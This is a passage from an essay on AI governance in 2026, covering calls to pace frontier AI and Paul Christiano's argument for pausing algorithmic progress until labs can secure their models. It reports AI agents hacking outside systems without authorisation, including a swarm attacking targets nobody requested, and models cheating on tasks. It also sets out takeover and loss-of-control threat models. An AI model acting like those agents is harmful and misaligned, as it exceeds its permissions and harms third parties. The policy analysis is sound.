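The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that any federal bill should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. He may have taken this position because of the backlash, or he may have held it all along, since he had publicly fought an attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The qualifiers "primarily" and "most areas" leave open which state laws a federal bill could override.

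Christiano had imagined outsiders using published policies to demand more than the companies offered. The critics of Anthropic's bill did demand more, but they were correcting a draft the company had written in private.

### Whether a coordinated slowdown became more feasible

In 2023 Christiano did not expect governments to agree to a global pause without much clearer evidence of danger. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe the call was genuine, and told Scientific American that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

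In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

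That modest request is for the ability to slow down, with no commitment to use it, so it resembles the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher wanted governments to build. It was unusual for the names attached to it, which included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours.

People have been fairly quick to claim that the statement caused other events or was caused by them. Nolan writes that the hacking incidents prompted it, although its text is about automated research. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the August pauses were a "success story" for the statement. OpenAI used the statement's term "pacing" but cited Hugging Face and Astra as the reasons for the pause. The statement probably made it easier for a company to admit to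 slowing down, but it is harder to show that any company slowed down because of it.

Amodei, who had called a moratorium an extreme position in 2023, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down improvements to their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

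His plan has three parts:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

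Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He argued that in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

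Christiano had also thought time would be worth more later, but only about twice as much, so he did not think time in 2023 was worth almost nothing. Karnofsky believed in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. Amodei's comparison is also convenient for him, since it implies Anthropic lost little by scaling in the meantime. But he is probably right that the models of 2026 give researchers much more to study.

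Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to TheWrap. These responses give some support to Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top". As Amodei later described the race, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that the same strategy also draws everyone into a race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is still nowhere near safe enough.

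TheWrap reported that some critics argued the kind of rules Amodei wanted would entrench Anthropic and hold back smaller competitors. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by the end of September. Alaga and Schuett had warned of this legal problem in 2023. Public agreement between chief executives may be risky until a government authorises it.

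The US government did not want to authorise it. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb the country's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than a joint halt.

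In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human involvement), and a way to pace the frontier. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

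Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's answer doesn't separate feasibility from desirability, so a reader can't tell whether he would accept a global pause if China did. Leahy and Alfour had demanded the same kind of candour in 2023, and Christiano had provided it.

Hours after Amodei published his proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how the plan would be enforced and what governments would do.

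The scheme looks like a scaling policy for the whole industry, and measurement is again a weak point. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

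The elections of November 2026 made federal legislation more likely. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash. If every Democrat supported a bill, getting past a filibuster would take four Republican senators, and overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks getting past a filibuster is probably achievable, but overriding a veto would be pretty hard unless supporters weakened the bill until it was not especially useful.

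Some narrower measures might get enough votes from both parties. One would make companies secure their models' weights against theft by China before they train anything more powerful. Christiano suggested almost the same rule in 2023.

Wiblin mainly credits the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", with building support in Congress. Neither event resulted from the scaling policies, but the policies had given legislators thresholds, evaluators and safety reports to work with. Wiblin expects that changing Trump's mind, or finding enough votes to override him, will take another demonstration of what AI can do that is at least as shocking.

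## Christiano's 2026 call to slow down now

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series on AI safety, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The three evenings covered alignment, control over self-improving AI, and governance, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026). He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November, he argued that the leading labs should pause part of their research until they could protect it from theft. He spoke for himself on both occasions.

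### The estimates and their conditions

Christiano said that after a takeover, Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop the AI systems as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He thought many people would quite likely die during or soon after a takeover, and that it would be terrible even if nobody did.

He gave several probabilities between September and November, each with a different scope.

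| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
| 9 September | The same within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 9 November | AI takeover, no period given | Something like a coin flip | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
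| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed, without precautions that slow them much |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Development does not slow |

The September figures come from a footnote in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. The coin-flip estimate is the easiest to misquote because it assumes developers take the very fastest route. Christiano didn't expect them to, so he hoped the real probability was much lower, though he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In his introduction to the lectures, Wiblin spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", as if that were Christiano's estimate for the world's current path.

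The figures are reasonably consistent. A one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, combined with a coin-flip chance that it takes over, gives a risk of about 17% for the year, which is "significantly more than 10%". This is only a rough check, since Christiano did not say that the coin flip applied to superintelligence arriving that soon.

How much his estimate rose between September and November is less clear. In proportional terms, the September figure of 4% was already nearer 10% than 1%, since it is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. But according to extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), he told Patel that over the previous two months two things had made him expect much faster progress. One was how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science. The other was reporting by METR and Anthropic, which he took to show that the pace of AI progress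 had roughly doubled over 6 to 12 months.

He developed the first point in the second lecture. He argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He accepted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but said it also gets more money and attention. He saw no evidence that progress would slow by itself in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In September he had written that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. He thought that within six months of full automation, there could be more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's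 language models.

Christiano acknowledged that his exact numbers had little support, telling his audience that he had no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar events to compare it with. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained in September that Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science". The same complaint could be made about Christiano's estimates, but the lack of a model is no reason to think the risk is small.

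Hinton, who hosted the lectures, found them frightening. He had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, and now he was hearing 18 months. He said he would pass this on that Friday to the leaders of the European Union's 27 countries, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

### Why stopping later might not work

Christiano argues that a lab's plan to keep going for now and stop when its models become too dangerous, however reasonable, will probably fail unless the lab slows down first.

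Christiano thinks that if a lab automated its own research and its models improved very quickly, it would quite likely be unable at some point to control what it was producing. If the lab noticed, it would want to stop and keep the model out of use. But he thinks security at the leading labs is so weak that there is a good chance someone would steal the model or the techniques for building it would leak.

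Whoever had them could then carry on, so the lab's decision to stop would no longer keep dangerous AI from being developed. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the lab would also be in a neck-and-neck race with a new rival even less able to proceed safely. The theft would therefore make the usual argument against slowing down alone, that others will continue regardless, much stronger.

Labs would need to protect their techniques as well as their weights. A thief who copies the weights gets one working model immediately, while one who learns the techniques needs chips and time but can go on to build the next model too. Improving security takes time, and rapid algorithmic progress leaves less of it. The proposal, as Patel (2026) summarises it in *Paul Christiano*, is therefore to pause further algorithmic progress until labs can secure both their weights and their research secrets.

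Christiano gave other reasons besides theft for doubting a later stop. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he predicted in October that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. A lab might therefore miss the moment to stop. In the second lecture, he said that going without powerful AI is risky while other companies and countries are using it. So even a lab that noticed the danger and had kept its model secure might face serious risks if it stopped.

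Fast progress also weakens the kind of scaling policy he supported in 2023. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months. Mowshowitz describes a scenario from the interview in which ten years of AI progress happen in one, so three months would contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate. A lab can test more often, but it can't easily rebuild its security ten times faster. AI might help, and Mowshowitz suggests that a model kept inside the company could help protect itself. But the lab would then be trusting a model to guard its own weights just when it had begun to doubt its control over that model.

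### What he would slow

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's proposal as a pause in "certain kinds of algorithmic progress". Work on security and alignment would continue, and people could keep using existing models. In 2023, by contrast, Christiano's preferred global pause also covered the production of some computing hardware.

The pause's end point is less clear. In Patel's summary, the pause lasts until the labs are secure, a large but fairly well-defined engineering job. Mowshowitz describes a pause that lasts until both security and alignment are ready. That could take far longer, because Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects fixes for models that cheat on their tasks, and better ways of grading their work, to help only for the next few generations of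 models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during the rapid acceleration, and a lab that resumed as soon as its weights were safe would be relying on this.

The first lecture supports the longer version. Christiano called the existing fixes for misaligned models promising but partial, and said developers might need to slow or stop development along its current path. Christiano and Wiblin say the aim of slowing now is to have the security, governance and risk management to "hit the brakes later when it counts". On this reading, the pause ends when labs can stop safely, and they might need to stop again soon afterwards.

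A pause on algorithms would also be hard to define and to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but a better training method is harder to detect because it may be only a few lines of code. It is also hard to separate research that makes a model more capable from research that makes it safer. Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to get models to do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Someone with access to a lab's internal research would have to judge which projects the pause covered.

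### What he asks of companies and governments

In his September statement, Christiano wrote that AI developers have a lot of power to improve the situation on their own. He wanted them to strengthen their safety measures and slow development as necessary. He also asked them to publish evidence about the risks and about how well their protections work, and to develop shared safety standards. The third lecture covered similar topics, including transparency, shared standards, international coordination and what slowing down would involve.

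He did not think companies could do enough by themselves. He wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, so that the same precautions applied everywhere. He did not say what level would be acceptable. His 4% estimate for a single year was already higher than the "1% or a couple of percent" he had suggested to Patel in 2023 as a target for developers in an ideal world.

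Any international arrangement would have to include China, the country most likely to steal a model in Christiano's scenario. Better security and an agreement with China would partly substitute for each other, but either could fail, which is a good reason to work on both. If American labs could protect their models, they could slow down without trusting anyone else to do so. A theft would be less likely to start a race if China had agreed to slow down and other countries could verify that it was doing so.

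Security is probably the easier place to start. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' model weights, and so has more extensive access to the leading models than the US government does. He says nobody in Congress likes this, which improves the chances of a law on securing weights. He also thinks stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling would help the United States negotiate if it ever wanted a treaty with China. Christiano supported a similar use of export controls in 2023.

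### Objections to slowing now

If theft has already begun, slowing down would shrink the American labs' lead, because rivals could keep working with whatever they had stolen while the labs stood still. This drawback is easy to overlook in the argument for slowing down. Christiano's proposal therefore works best if security can improve quickly, or if what thieves can take today is much less dangerous than what they could take in a year. The second condition follows from his forecast of rapid progress, but nobody has shown that security can improve quickly.

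Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up with the top American labs, even if those labs paused for a substantial period. He accepts that the theft of weights could matter much more. He thinks a state could almost certainly steal a model that runs on several companies' cloud services around the world, while a lab has at least some chance of protecting a model it keeps to itself. He disagrees here more with people who fear any pause than with Christiano. If rivals can't catch up without stealing, a lab that secures its secrets can pause without being overtaken.

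A pause now could also come before most people understand what is at stake. The public might treat it as a business decision and lose interest. If nothing dramatic had happened after a year, companies could resume with little opposition, and it would be harder to call for another pause. Opinion surveys are some evidence against this. Wiblin cites one in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But people who say this in a survey may not accept the economic cost of a pause.

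Christiano's theft argument is a partial answer. If the public will only understand the danger once someone has built a very dangerous model, theft may by then have removed the option to pause. A pause justified by security also requires less public understanding than one justified by extinction risk, because a senator worried only about Chinese spying can support it.

Some people would rather prepare for a slowdown than start one now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the US government should take steps it would have little reason to regret if the risks turn out to be exaggerated, so that it can slow automated AI research later if necessary. They warn that slowing down has serious downsides, such as delayed medical cures. They think that with the right preparation, AI might even advance faster than it does today while the risks stay manageable. This plan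 is sensible if there are several years to prepare. But if Christiano is right that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, preparation might not finish in time unless development slows in the meantime.

Much therefore depends on the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people were right to shorten their timelines. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks METR's report on Anthropic, which changed many people's minds, contained roughly what anyone listening to the companies should have expected. He thinks a good plan has to work whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or later, and he still concludes that "we need more time".

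A slowdown that lasts until security is good enough meets that test fairly well, since its end doesn't depend on a date. The publicity around it might fail the test. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the warnings were wrong, even though a 10% risk of takeover means a 90% chance that none happens.

Another case for slowing now doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving within a year. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, made it in an interview recorded in June, well before the METR report. Irving expected that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and thought the companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Reed's (2026) summary of the interview, he saw no compelling evidence that the plans would still work as systems went from human-level to superhuman. He wanted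 to slow down immediately and use the time for a much wider range of alignment research. Better security would do little to address his concern about alignment.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Christiano's view has changed most clearly on timing. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel described Christiano's 2023 timelines for very advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026, Christiano gave about a one in three chance for the next year alone if development didn't slow. The two forecasts may not use exactly the same definition, but that doesn't explain so large a difference. He told Patel that his most obvious mistake was expecting things to move far more slowly than they had.

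His view of the total risk has changed less. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no time limit. His September 2026 estimate of 15% covers only three years, so his overall estimate has probably risen. He had expected the danger to come later, but he had never thought it was small.

In 2023 Christiano thought governments would need much clearer evidence of danger before they agreed to a global pause. He now cites AI systems that hacked real companies and a sudden run of mathematical results, which he called "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He seems to regard this as enough evidence to act on, but his 2023 prediction was about what governments would accept, and the evidence has not persuaded the US government.

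Christiano has become more willing to ask companies to slow down first. In 2023 he supported company policies as an early step and thought binding regulation was the most realistic answer to a large risk. He still thinks coordination is necessary, but he now stresses how much a developer can do alone, including slowing down. But Rodriguez points out that no company wants to go first, even if they all agree a slowdown would be safer. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI said in 2025 that it might loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without such safeguards.

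Christiano's 2023 reasoning can support this call, although it looks like a reversal of his doubts about unilateral pauses. He guessed then that a later day of delay was worth two in 2023, so a pause in 2023 would achieve nothing if catch-up growth took back half of it. If the period of very powerful AI is about to begin, a day next year is no longer worth twice as much as a day now. If the two are worth the same and catch-up growth still takes back half, each day of pause gains half a day. The gain is larger if theft might prevent anyone from using the later time.

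Hardware overhang is still a problem, because automated researchers could use any chips stockpiled during the pause as soon as it ended. Fewer chips would accumulate during a short pause for security than during a long one for alignment, so the size of this problem also depends on when the pause would end, which is uncertain.

The condition for the pause also appears in METR's 2023 outline of scaling policies, under which developers had to stop building dangerous models that they couldn't protect from theft. But METR's rule applied once tests had found the dangerous capability, while Christiano now wants labs to stop because they might reach it soon. This change in his position follows from his doubts that labs would notice the danger or be able to stop once they had.

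Christiano has mostly applied his old view to new facts. He wrote in 2023 that an immediate pause would be the safest course in an ideal world, and he called continuing defensible only "for now". Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. But the change in timing undermines part of his 2023 advice. He recommended policies that would lead to regulation over several years, and he now thinks there may be only months left. Anthropic's promise to stop when its protections fell behind would have been useful in that situation, but the company had dropped it nine months before he spoke.

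### His seat on the OpenAI board

Christiano made his call to slow down while sitting on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, one of the companies he wanted to slow. In September he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining the board because OpenAI could significantly reduce it "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He wanted people to judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

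News coverage was more suspicious. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that Christiano was joining as OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny, after its agents broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal and not a reassuring one. Others were concerned about his advisory work for the US government. He recuses himself from OpenAI matters there, but Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* argued that his recusal would not calm widespread concern about the industry's influence on policy.

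The best defence of the seat is that it gives him some power over what he is worried about. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. A veto on releases would not be enough to carry out his proposal, though, because his theft argument concerns a model that the lab has built but not released. The committee would have to act earlier, on research and security inside the company. It oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, but its power to delay research is less clear than its power to block a product.

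The seat may also make him less frank in public. BetaKit reported that at the October press briefing he discussed AI safety in general rather than the decisions of particular companies or governments, though his government role could explain that just as well. He has not avoided embarrassing OpenAI, since he used its hacking incident as a central example in the lectures. But he has asked the leading labs to pause their work on algorithms, and OpenAI is the one where he has a vote on safety. If OpenAI continues at full speed, he will have to say whether he tried to stop it.
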